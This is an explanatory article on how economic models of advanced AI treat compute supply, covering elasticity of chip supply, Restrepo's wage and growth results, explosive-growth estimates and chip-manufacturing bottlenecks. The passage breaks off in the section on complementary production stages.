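# Endogenous compute production in economic models of advanced AI: how chip supply responds to demand for AI

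## What does it mean to treat compute as endogenous?

Compute is the computing capacity that firms use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). In economic models of advanced AI, it has much the same role as land and machinery in older growth models: output depends on it, and its owners earn income from it. These models must therefore specify where compute comes from. Many assume how much there will be each year. Others assume a price at which buyers can have as much as they want. A model can also include the firms that make chips and build data centres, and let them respond to prices, costs, delays and expected sales. Economists call compute *endogenous* when the model determines it in this way, and *exogenous* when the modeller sets it beforehand.

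How a model treats compute affects its predictions about how quickly AI takes over human work. Suppose AI systems become good enough to do most bookkeeping, so firms want much more compute. If compute is scarce, its price jumps and human bookkeepers may remain the cheaper option for years. If factories can make more chips at the old price, machines take over the work quickly. A model that assumes a fixed path for the quantity of compute, or for its price, builds in one of these outcomes.

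### Measuring compute

Engineers measure AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps. Compute is the number of these operations that hardware can perform per unit of time. Nvidia's H100 chip performs around 10<sup>15</sup> a second, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> a year. It cost about $30,000 when *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research group Epoch AI, used it as a benchmark, so each dollar spent on the chip bought roughly 10<sup>18</sup> operations a year, excluding the cost of cooling, power and networking. Analysts now often express the world's compute in "H100-equivalents".

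Developers use compute to train models and to run them. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model performs well, and inference is running the finished model. Training is a fixed cost because a developer can copy the weights to any number of machines, whereas each use of the model takes more compute. Both draw on the same pool of compute. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Final training runs are only part of the research half, and in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments. Developers can also substitute training and inference for each other, within limits. By the rule of thumb in *GATE*, ten to a hundred times more compute at inference replaces about ten times more training, for instance by generating many candidate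 answers and picking the best, but this substitution stops working after a few powers of ten.

It also matters whether a figure refers to the installed stock or to yearly additions. By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total, of which perhaps 16 million were running, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated by allowing a quarter of a year for installation. The stock had tripled during that year, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. *GATE* links the two quantities in one equation:

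$$\dot{Q} = I_q H - \delta_Q Q$$

Here $Q$ is the compute stock, $\dot{Q}$ is its rate of change, $I_q$ is investment in new hardware, and $H$ is the number of operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. The share of the stock lost each year to wear and obsolescence is $\delta_Q$, which is about 30 percent in the model.

Under this equation, the stock can keep growing after spending stops growing. As an illustration, suppose the 20 million is the stock and it tripled in a year, so about 13 million of those units were new. If sellers added another 13 million the next year, the stock would rise by two-thirds before losses, or by a little over a third after losing 30 percent of the old chips. If sales and the loss rate stayed the same, the stock would level off at around 44 million, where additions equal losses.

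Effective compute is the stock of compute, $Q$, multiplied by software efficiency, $S$, which rises as algorithms improve. If $S$ doubles, each operation achieves what two did before. Studies that *GATE* draws on find that the raw compute needed for a given benchmark result halves every 9 to 16 months. According to figures that *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian, 2025) adapted from earlier work, algorithmic progress in language models over 2014–2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in training compute, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware. A better algorithm improves every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip design helps only as firms buy the new chips.

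Even raw compute is an imperfect measure of AI supply. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A modeller who counted only operations would have missed much of the growth in what customers were buying.

### Exogenous and endogenous variables

In a model of ice-cream sales on a beach, the temperature is exogenous because it affects how many cones people want, but nothing that happens at the kiosks affects it. The price of a cone and the number sold are endogenous because the model calculates them from what buyers will pay and what sellers must spend. An exogenous variable can still change over time, as the temperature does over a summer, but the causes of that change lie outside the model.

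By that test, compute is exogenous even in some models where it grows enormously. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) lets the compute stock grow without bound but describes progress in computing as "assumed exogenous", so the stock would follow the same path if AI turned out to be worthless. This matters little for the paper's very long-run results, which require only that compute eventually become large enough, but it matters more for the years before then. Thompson and colleagues, the paper's discussants, objected that the assumption "hides some exceptionally important economic dynamics" during the transition, and urged future modellers to make compute production endogenous. They worried partly that growth in compute might slow, in which case the transition could last so long that it mattered more than the long-run outcome.

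### Three supply curves

A supply curve gives the quantity that sellers provide at each price. For compute, the natural price is the rental price, which is what a customer pays to use a unit of capacity for an hour or a year.

If the quantity of a good is set by assumption, its supply curve is vertical. Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Elasticity of Supply* gives the standard example of Picasso's paintings, which are fixed in number because no price can produce another one. In Restrepo's model, the supply curve for compute is also vertical at each date and shifts right over time, so more demand can only raise the price. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) places specialized compute among the things in fixed or slowly adjusting supply, so its scarcity generates rent for the owners. In that model, however, a fixed stock of chips earns lasting rent only while a limit on throughput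 binds, so idle chips would command no scarcity price even if their number were fixed.

A model that takes the price of compute as given has a horizontal supply curve, so buyers can get any quantity at that price. Toothpicks are the textbook example, since manufacturers can make far more of them at the same unit cost by felling a few more trees. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews a model in which a robot costs a fixed amount of output no matter how many the economy builds. These robots represent machines in general rather than chips, but the assumption is the same. More demand leads to more machines, as fast as savings can pay for them, without raising their price. Because the quantity is endogenous and only the price is exogenous, such a model can include firms investing in AI hardware and still leave out the difficulty of expanding its supply.

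Which of the two is the better approximation depends largely on who is buying. A growing city can buy more oil at the going price, but the world as a whole can get more oil only at a higher cost. *GATE* makes the same point about chips, where small purchasers face a roughly constant cost per unit but large investments at the global level face sharply rising costs. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent a whole data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its rival xAI. The deal sharply increased Anthropic's supply without changing the world's. A horizontal curve may therefore suit a study of one company's decisions, but it is hard to defend when every company expands at once.

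Between the two extremes lies an upward-sloping curve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, use a compact version:

$$X = \kappa\, p^{\eta}$$

where $X$ is the quantity of compute, $p$ its price, $\kappa$ the scale of the infrastructure, and $\eta$ the price elasticity of supply, meaning the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. (If cocoa becomes 10 percent dearer and growers sell 3 percent more, the elasticity is 0.3.) With $\eta$ at zero the quantity stays at $\kappa$ whatever the price, and the curve is vertical. As $\eta$ grows without limit the curve flattens into a horizontal line. So the older assumptions are the two ends of a range, and a modeller who picks either end has decided in advance whether higher demand raises the price or the quantity. Esposito and Zhang's version is still a bare one, since the curve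 has no separate stock and no construction delay and compute responds at once.

### What happens when demand doubles

Let demand be $X = D\,p^{-\varepsilon}$, where $D$ is the strength of demand and $\varepsilon$ the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut back when the price rises by one percent. Setting demand equal to supply and taking logarithms gives

$$\Delta \ln p = \frac{\Delta \ln D}{\eta + \varepsilon}, \qquad \Delta \ln X = \eta\,\Delta \ln p$$

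In words, the change in the log price is the demand shift divided by the sum of the supply and demand elasticities.

This example uses round numbers to show how the formula behaves. Demand for compute doubles at any given price, so the shift is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and the elasticity of demand is 1.

| Elasticity of supply | Change in price | Change in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (vertical) | +100% | 0% |
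| 0.2 | +78% | +12% |
| 2 | +26% | +59% |
| Infinite (horizontal) | 0% | +100% |

Total spending on compute doubles in every row because the demand elasticity is 1, so you can't tell from a doubling of AI spending alone how much more compute buyers got. If buyers are less sensitive to price, with a demand elasticity of 0.5, the same doubling of demand raises the price by about 169 percent at a supply elasticity of 0.2.

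Price changes of this size would affect which tasks firms automate. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm automates a task when the compute costs less than the labour it saves. The most compute a task can use and still be worth automating is therefore inversely proportional to the price of compute. If wages and AI efficiency stay the same, the 78 percent price rise lowers that limit by 44 percent, and the 26 percent rise lowers it by 21 percent.

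Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, and that demand for tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) grows about tenfold a year at current prices. With these rates, the formula implies that the price would nearly triple in a year if supply grew no faster than its trend and the elasticity of demand were 1. That result is no more certain than the demand estimates, which Epoch AI calls highly uncertain. The tenfold figure rests largely on the number of tokens that Google and other providers actually processed. Supply had already met demand at those quantities, partly through smaller and more efficient models, so they don't show how far the demand curve itself moved.

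### Why supply responds slowly, and then more

Supply is inelastic when unit cost climbs steeply as output expands. Over a few weeks, firms can expand output by almost nothing. Economists call this the market period, and Macmillan's textbook chapter *Elasticity of Supply* describes the quantity available as fixed during it, so that only the price can change. In the short run, firms can vary their labour and materials but not their plant. In the long run, they can build new plant, and other firms can enter the industry. Fine Scotch whisky is an extreme case, since a distiller who makes more in response to a high price today must wait ten years to sell it as ten-year-old whisky. A chip factory takes about two years from the start of construction to production.

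An elasticity of supply therefore means little without a time horizon. The middle rows of the table could describe the same industry at two dates. Soon after demand doubles, the price of compute is 78 percent higher and the quantity is 12 percent higher. Some years later, once new factories are running, the price has fallen to 26 percent above its original level and the quantity has risen to 59 percent above its original level.

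The stock of compute also responds slowly because each year's production is only part of it, though this delays compute less than most durable goods. Suppose a high price leads factories to produce 10 percent more in a year than they otherwise would. If the stock triples that year, new output makes up two-thirds of the year-end stock, which ends up nearly 7 percent larger than it would have been. If new output is only 3 percent of the stock, the increase is 0.3 percent. An industry growing as fast as AI hardware can therefore correct a shortage sooner than a mature one, provided its factories can raise output.

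Suppliers can respond in three ways. The quickest is to get more out of existing capacity. A bicycle maker can run its factory for longer hours, and American farmers who see wheat prices jump can switch acreage from other crops at the next planting, an example from Macmillan's *What Factors Determine the Price Elasticity of Supply?*. Chipmakers can likewise run their lines harder or switch some of them to AI chips. Data-centre operators can put new hardware to use sooner. Epoch AI noted that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, cut the time between receiving hardware and earning money from it from about three months to a matter of weeks during 2025. These gains are limited, because a production line cannot run for more than 24 hours a day, and switching it to AI chips makes whatever it made before scarcer.

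New chip factories take years and large sums to build, and they are profitable only if chip prices stay high enough for long enough after they open. They increase the amount of compute added each year for as long as they run, which is why they account for most of the difference between short-run and long-run supply elasticity.

Better technology shifts the whole supply curve. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, by about 65 percent in units, but the computing power shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI, because the newer chips were more powerful. Such progress raises $\kappa$ in the formula. If $\kappa$ and demand both double, the price ends where it started and the quantity is twice as large, even with an elasticity of supply near zero. Unlike the extra output from factory overtime, the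 gain remains when the price drops. The progress is endogenous, and so part of the supply response, if high prices funded more research that improved the chip designs. It is exogenous if the designs would have improved on the same schedule anyway.

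## What do models predict when the path or price of compute is assumed?

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given and studies what happens to output and wages after an economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). Other models fix the price of compute instead. Some of these models' predictions hold under almost any account of supply, while others follow directly from what the modeller assumed about compute.

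### Work done by people or by compute

In Restrepo's model, output requires many kinds of work, such as growing food, diagnosing patients and writing novels. One person does one unit of work per period, and a computer can do the same unit by using $\alpha$ units of compute. The total amount of work of kind $\omega$ is therefore

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the labour and $Q(\omega)$ the compute that go into it. An infinite $\alpha$ means that nobody yet knows how to do the work with a computer. All uses of compute together cannot exceed the stock:

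$$\sum_\omega Q(\omega) \le Q$$

Compute that a hospital uses for diagnosis cannot also steer lorries, so using it has an opportunity cost even after the owner has paid for the chips. Output has constant returns to scale, so doubling every kind of work doubles output. Markets are competitive, so workers earn what the last unit of labour adds to output, and owners of compute earn what the last unit of compute adds.

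Restrepo then makes two assumptions about progress. One is that AGI arrives, meaning that $\alpha$ becomes finite for every kind of work and settles at a final value. AGI in this sense is a set of recipes for turning compute into work, some of which may need so much compute that they are too expensive to use. Therapy, for instance, might have a very high $\alpha$, assuming that enough compute would eventually make up for the missing human touch. For physical work, $Q$ stands for a bundle of compute and energy that controls machines.

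For the other assumption, that compute grows without bound, Restrepo appeals to history. The world's computers went from 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 1980 to 10<sup>18</sup> in 2007 and later reached about 10<sup>21</sup>, and one estimate of what is possible in the long run is 10<sup>54</sup>. (Strictly speaking, a limit of any size contradicts "without bound", but this one is too far off to matter.)

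The model also separates bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more valuable, for output to grow without limit. Producing energy and feeding people are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth. Hospitality and crafts may be examples, and Restrepo suggests that academic economics may be another.

Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. If they left one bottleneck task entirely to people while compute did the rest, growth in the compute stock would increase the supply of everything except that task. An extra unit of that task would eventually become valuable enough to justify using $\alpha$ units of compute to produce it. People might still do the task alongside machines.

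### Why wages stop following output

Once compute does some of every kind of work, a worker is worth exactly the compute that he or she saves. Workers and chips then form a single pool of resources. If every kind of work is a bottleneck, constant returns make output proportional to that pool:

$$Y = A\Big(Q + \sum_s \text{CEU}(s)\,H(s)\Big)$$

Here $H(s)$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $A$ is the output from one more unit of compute. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the compute needed to replace one of those people in the most compute-intensive task they can do. Supplementary work that people keep for themselves adds one more term, which stays bounded however much compute there is.

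An invented economy with two tasks, bookkeeping and repairs, illustrates the change. Output is the square root of the amount of bookkeeping times the amount of repairs. Computers need 1 unit of compute for a unit of bookkeeping and 4 for a unit of repairs. There are 100 workers, who each do one unit of repairs. While all $Q$ units of compute go to bookkeeping, output is $\sqrt{100\,Q}$, and the wage rises with compute because repairs become scarce relative to bookkeeping. At 400 units of compute, the wage reaches 1 and the price of compute has fallen to 0.25, so four units of compute cost as much as a repairer. Beyond 400 units, firms use compute for repairs as well, and output is $(Q + 400)/4$.

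| Compute | Who does repairs | Output | Price of compute | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | People | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 400 | People | 200 | 0.25 | 1 | 50% |
| 10,000 | People and computers | 2,600 | 0.25 | 1 | 3.8% |
| 1,000,000 | People and computers | 250,100 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.04% |

Restrepo proves the same pattern for any production function with constant returns. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as compute, although in the example output grew only half as fast as compute until firms began to automate repairs. The wage for each skill can't exceed $A \times \text{CEU}(s)$, the value of the compute that would replace the worker. People who do supplementary work earn less than this, because firms would automate their jobs too if they earned more. Since output keeps growing after wages stop, labour's share of income goes to zero.

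Workers as a group nevertheless earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no AI. If a small fraction of the workforce moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they used to. Competitive markets already get the most output from the available resources, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore already be earning at least their old wages. This reasoning fails if the zone needs land or some other scarce input that the AI economy also uses. Thompson and colleagues also objected that a gain relative to no automation does not show that workers would gain from further automation of today's partly automated economy.

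### Two kinds of transition

Restrepo works out two extreme routes an economy can take to this long run. In a compute-binding transition, engineers know how to automate a task before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as it becomes feasible.

The table shows a compute-binding transition, assuming that the algorithm for repairs exists from the start. The wage climbs to 1 without a jump and stays there. When workers can do several tasks, firms first automate the one that needs the least compute. While workers are leaving that task, their wage falls in step with the price of compute. Once they have all left, the wage rises again because the remaining tasks are becoming scarcer. This repeats until only the task that needs the most compute is left, which firms automate when the wage has risen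 to the full cost of replacing the worker. Every wage follows a continuous path, and total wages rise throughout. To prove this, Restrepo assumes that all work is a bottleneck and that more compute in one part of the economy raises the value of labour in the others.

Now suppose that the algorithm for repairs arrives only when the example economy has 10,000 units of compute. Just before it arrives, output is 1,000, the wage is 5 and the price of compute is 0.05. Just after, output is 2,600, the wage is 1 and the price of compute is 0.25. Repairers lose 80 percent of their pay, and compute becomes five times as expensive because it has a new use. In the general model, output always jumps at such moments, and the price of compute may jump too. Workers always take a pay cut when firms automate the last task that only they could do, while the automation of earlier tasks can move their wages either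 way. The repairers are an example of what Thompson and colleagues had in mind, since they earned more under partial automation than under full automation.

Both routes lead to a wage of 1, but whether repairers earn more than that for a while depends on whether the algorithm or the 400th unit of compute comes first. A modeller who says that compute binds is therefore also claiming that its supply grows slowly relative to what AI can do. If chipmakers responded quickly enough to high prices, a compute-binding transition could become an algorithm-binding one.

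Restrepo expects that the real transition could mix the two, and evidence from late 2026 supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. For that work, AI has to improve before more chips can help. But demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so other uses were waiting for compute.

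### Which results depend on the path of compute

In this model, the wage cap and the fall of labour's share to zero follow if compute grows without bound, but the growth rate of output depends on how fast compute grows. Output grows at the same rate as compute, so the model forecasts 20 percent output growth only if compute is assumed to grow by 20 percent. If the stock of compute rose by the same number of chips every year, it would still grow without bound and labour's share would still go to zero, but the growth rate of output would fall towards zero.

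The path matters even more when AI does scientific research. Restrepo lets research raise a productivity level $Z$ that multiplies all output:

$$\frac{\dot{Z}}{Z} = Z^{-\beta}\, G$$

where $G$ is the amount of scientific work and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as $Z$ rises. When compute can do all of the research, $G$ eventually grows in proportion to compute. Productivity can then grow at a steady rate only if $Z^{\beta}$ keeps pace with compute, so $Z$ grows at $g_Q/\beta$, where $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute. Output is productivity times compute, and its growth rate is the sum of the two:

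$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

This result requires more than unbounded growth in compute, so Restrepo assumes exponential growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate for the American economy by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that corresponds to a $1/\beta$ of about 0.32. With that value, if compute grew by 30 percent a year, output would grow by about 40 percent.

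The best division of compute between research and production also depends on $g_Q$. Restrepo finds that the share for research should start high, if science lags behind what the available compute could achieve, and then decline to

$$\lambda^* = \frac{g_Q}{\beta\rho + (1+\beta)\gamma g_Q}$$

where $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future and $\gamma$ measures its dislike of uneven consumption over time. As an illustration, take $\rho$ = 2 percent, $\gamma$ = 1 and the same estimate of $1/\beta$. The share is then about 23 percent if compute grows at 30 percent a year and about 16 percent if it grows at 3 percent.

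Restrepo concludes that automated science need not cause a growth explosion, because that would take an exploding amount of compute. This is true almost by construction in a model that sets the path of compute in advance, since the extra output from better science can't be used to buy more chips and speed up science further. Erdil and Besiroglu study economies in which people can invest output in research and in more machines, including AI workers. Growth then accelerates without limit if the returns to research and the returns to scale in production add up to more than one. With the same 0.32 for research and constant returns in production, the sum is 1.32. Similar assumptions about technology thus give steady exponential growth in one model and accelerating growth in the other, and the main difference is whether output can be used to buy compute.

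### AI workers at a fixed price

The opposite shortcut is to fix the price of compute and let savings determine the quantity. Erdil and Besiroglu used it in 2023 to ask how cheap an AI worker would have to be for the economy to grow by more than 30 percent a year, their definition of explosive growth. They deliberately left out technological progress. In their model, output depends on workers $L$ and ordinary capital $K$:

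$$Y = B\,L^{0.7}K^{0.3}$$

where $B$ is a fixed level of productivity and $L$ counts people and AI systems alike. An AI system that does the work of one person costs $\bar{c}$ dollars, however many the economy buys. If people save a fraction $s$ of output and put a fraction $f$ of those savings into AI workers, the workforce grows according to

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \frac{s f\, Y}{\bar{c}} - \delta_L L$$

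where $\delta_L$ is the rate at which AI workers wear out. Before AI, an economy that invested more and more per worker ran into diminishing returns, because it couldn't build people. Here it can build workers and capital together, and so it can keep growing through investment alone.

Long-run growth is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes into AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated $B$ from the American economy of 2019, which had about $20 trillion of output, $70 trillion of capital and 180 million workers. Leaving out wear, they found a growth rate of about $1262\, s\, \bar{c}^{-0.7}$ a year. Setting this to at least 0.3 gives

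$$\bar{c} \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

The estimated price of an AI worker is based on a best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and on the assumption that AI software is as efficient as the brain. At 2023 hardware prices, this came to about $15,000 per worker. The inequality then requires a saving rate of about 20 percent, which is normal for Western countries.

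The answer is sensitive to its inputs. If matching a brain takes 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, also within the range of serious estimates, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If instead AI workers and capital lose 30 percent of their value a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 percent, a rate some East Asian economies have reached.

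Erdil and Besiroglu also let investment lag behind savings and found that a delay of a few years could cut growth to about 60 percent of its original rate. They considered this effect small compared with the other uncertainties, but it would reduce 30 percent growth to less than 19 percent. With an average delay of a little over three years, getting back to 30 percent would require doubling the saving rate.

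They also conceded that their calculation "overlooks how demand could influence the price of computation". As a rough illustration, with output of $20 trillion and a saving rate of 20 percent, the 70 percent of saving that goes into AI workers is $2.8 trillion a year. At $15,000 each, that buys about 190 million AI workers in the first year. Each needs roughly one H100-equivalent of compute, and chipmakers sold only about 13 million of those worldwide in 2025. Demand from one country for fourteen times that number would surely raise the price. If it doubled the cost of an AI worker, growth at the same saving rate would fall from 30 percent to about 18 percent.

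Other factors could lower the cost. Erdil and Besiroglu expected hardware costs to halve about every two and a half years, and software might come to use compute more efficiently than the brain does. They left out robots, which would add to the cost. Because they had made so many simplifications, they did not strongly endorse the result and took it only as evidence that explosive growth "is not unlikely".

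### The case for modelling compute production

In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues called for economic models to treat compute as endogenous, citing several reasons to doubt that abundant compute would arrive on schedule. Some of their evidence quickly became outdated.

They argued, for example, that some kinds of work may need enormous amounts of compute. They pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that test whether an AI can infer and apply rules it has not seen before. In August 2025 the best AI score was 16 percent, against an average of 62 percent for people, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. Because the returns to extra compute diminish strongly, they thought matching people on tasks like these could take many orders of magnitude more compute.

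AI systems passed the human average within 16 months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85 percent on the private version of the test in results released on December 4, 2026. The best score was 91.25 percent, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. The winning programs can run offline, so they don't need access to a giant model in someone else's data centre. The scores don't show how much compute each answer took. Still, the world's compute stock was only a few times larger than in August 2025, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods.

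Some tasks are still expensive. A newer test, ARC-AGI-3, puts AI agents in interactive environments without telling them the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September at a cost of $26,000. Faisal reported that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent by December, though only with a special test setup. Compute needs still differ greatly between tasks, but it has become much harder to predict that a particular task will stay out of reach until compute is a thousand times more abundant.

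Thompson and colleagues worried about slowing compute growth because much of the past growth came from chips that did more per dollar, and that improvement has slowed for ordinary processors. Without such gains, ten times as much compute costs ten times as much money. But according to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was still growing 2.5-fold a year in November 2026. AI chips have also kept becoming more cost-effective. Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016.

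But rising spending accounts for a good part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a ninetyfold increase in three years, and another one would take the company's spending above $3 trillion a year. The recent record therefore doesn't settle whether compute growth will last. It mostly shows that firms were willing to pay for more compute when they expected to sell what it produced, a decision that an exogenous path leaves out.

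Better algorithms can make up for scarce compute, though Thompson and colleagues expect them to run into theoretical limits eventually. In Restrepo's model, the cost of automating a unit of work is the price of compute times $\alpha$, and better algorithms lower $\alpha$. This cost has been falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year, which they estimate is six times as fast as the price of compute fell. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

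*The Price of Progress* (2025), which Thompson co-wrote, gave a lower figure, 5- to 10-fold a year. Other estimates it discusses vary widely. For instance, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold a year on another.

These are declines in price, which can fall for reasons other than better algorithms. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given performance level falls 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggested that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. In a comment on their article, Nils Lehr added that AI companies were selling at a loss, so investors were paying for part of the decline. Neither effect lowers $\alpha$, so a modeller who attributed the full 13-fold decline to $\alpha$ would be treating competition and subsidies as technological progress.

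Finally, Thompson and colleagues pointed out that firms may not automate a task until long after it becomes feasible, because people remain cheaper. They cited Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied tasks that computer vision can already do. In that analysis, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. Thompson and colleagues added that if costs fell slowly enough, the economy could settle into a state in which compute stayed bounded, which would contradict Restrepo's assumption of abundant compute.

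Halving a cost every year for twenty years reduces it about a millionfold. At 13-fold a year, the same reduction would take less than five and a half years, and at the slower 4.7-fold rate about nine. So "decades" may be too pessimistic for work that consists almost entirely of computation. But the price of answering exam questions is a poor guide to the cost of a vision system in a bakery or a warehouse, where someone has to install cameras, fit the system into the daily routine and check its output. There is no reason to expect the cost of that work to fall 13-fold a year.

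### Can a long-run result do without a model of supply?

This critique is weaker against Restrepo's long-run results, because they depend on how much compute there is and not on how it came to be built. In the two-task economy, the wage is 1 once there are a million units of compute, whether a monopolist or a thousand competing firms built the chips and whether it took ten years or a hundred. Any model of supply in which compute grows without bound gives the same wage cap and the same vanishing labour share, provided the rest of the economy works as Restrepo assumes.

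Thompson and colleagues strengthened this defence by showing that unlimited growth doesn't require AGI in Restrepo's demanding sense. It is enough that computers can do some set of tasks whose expansion lets output grow without limit. People could keep other tasks, such as professional sport, in which customers care that a human does the work. But growth in their version still depends on ever more compute.

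A supply model would have to justify that remaining assumption. In the long run a unit of compute earns $A$ per period, and investors will keep adding to the stock only if this covers the cost of building and running each unit. When labour's share has gone to zero, all income goes to the owners of compute, but they must spend part of it replacing worn-out chips. How much they keep depends on what chips cost to make, which Restrepo's model doesn't include.

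The defence also leaves the timing open. In the model, labour's share can't exceed human workers' share of all computing capacity, human and machine. Suppose there are 4 billion workers and replacing each one takes between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the range that Restrepo uses. The AI chips running at the end of 2025 performed about 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second in total. That total would have to grow between 250-fold and 250,000-fold for the limit on labour's share to fall to one half. This would take about 6 to 13 years at the recent pace of 2.6-fold a year, or 21 to 47 years at 30 percent a year. Both paths satisfy the assumption that compute grows without bound.

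## How are AI chips made, and what limits rapid expansion?

One company designs an AI chip, a second makes the processor, a third makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the processor and memory. The finished chip then needs a place in a data centre with enough electricity to run it. Each stage has its own suppliers and its own delay in adding capacity, so the slowest stage determines how soon a large increase in compute is possible.

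### From design to data centre

Design determines how much computation a chip gets out of its silicon and memory. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the leading designers, and the last two work with outside partners such as Broadcom. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Patel, head of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance about every two years. Manufacturers can copy a finished design any number of times, so design affects the quality of chips more than the number that can be made.

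Factories called fabs make the processors on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of circuitry onto the wafer, and other machines add material, remove it or polish the surface flat before the next layer. A modern chip has up to a hundred layers and takes thousands of steps to make, according to Arena Magazine's *Teaching Sand to Think*. The fab then tests the wafer and cuts it into dies, the small rectangles that do the computing.

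The finest layers of an AI chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV lithography machines, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*. A summary of Patel's interview, *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. It also estimates that each gigawatt of AI data centres requires 3.5 machines. At that ratio, 70 new machines working only on AI chips would increase yearly production by enough chips for about 20 gigawatts of data centres. Patel expects EUV machines to become the tightest limit by 2030.

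TSMC, in Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips (chips that compute rather than store data). *GATE* cites construction times of 1.6 to 2.2 years for a fab (chip factory), but newer estimates are longer. The think tank CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) gives two to four years and sometimes more, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five. Location probably explains part of the difference, since CNAS cites a trade article reporting that construction takes twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan. The slow part is building the cleanroom, where a speck of dust can ruin a chip, and the manufacturer can't install new machines until it is ready.

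High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the processor and feeds it data. It consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, in fabs that also take years to build. The head of SK Hynix has said the current shortage could last until 2030.

Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Most AI chips use a TSMC process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), and smaller suppliers such as Amkor and Intel offer alternatives. Packaging capacity expands faster than fab capacity. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

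Even a factory with spare capacity can't deliver chips immediately. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that a logic wafer is complete about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale.

The last stage is building a data centre and supplying it with power. Patel said that a large part of Google's capital spending in 2026 went on data-centre construction for 2027 and deposits for turbines for 2028 and 2029, which suggests lead times of roughly one to three years. A grid connection can take even longer. High-voltage lines need permits, land and lengthy construction, so a power plant is sometimes ready before the line that would carry its electricity (Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). In West London, where data centres had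 taken up much of the grid's spare capacity, some housing projects faced a possible wait until 2037. Operators can shorten the wait by generating their own power, and Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

### Why doubling one stage may add nothing

A processor is useless without memory, and extra memory can't replace a missing processor. Economists call such inputs complements. The number of working chips, $N$, is close to what the scarcest stage allows:

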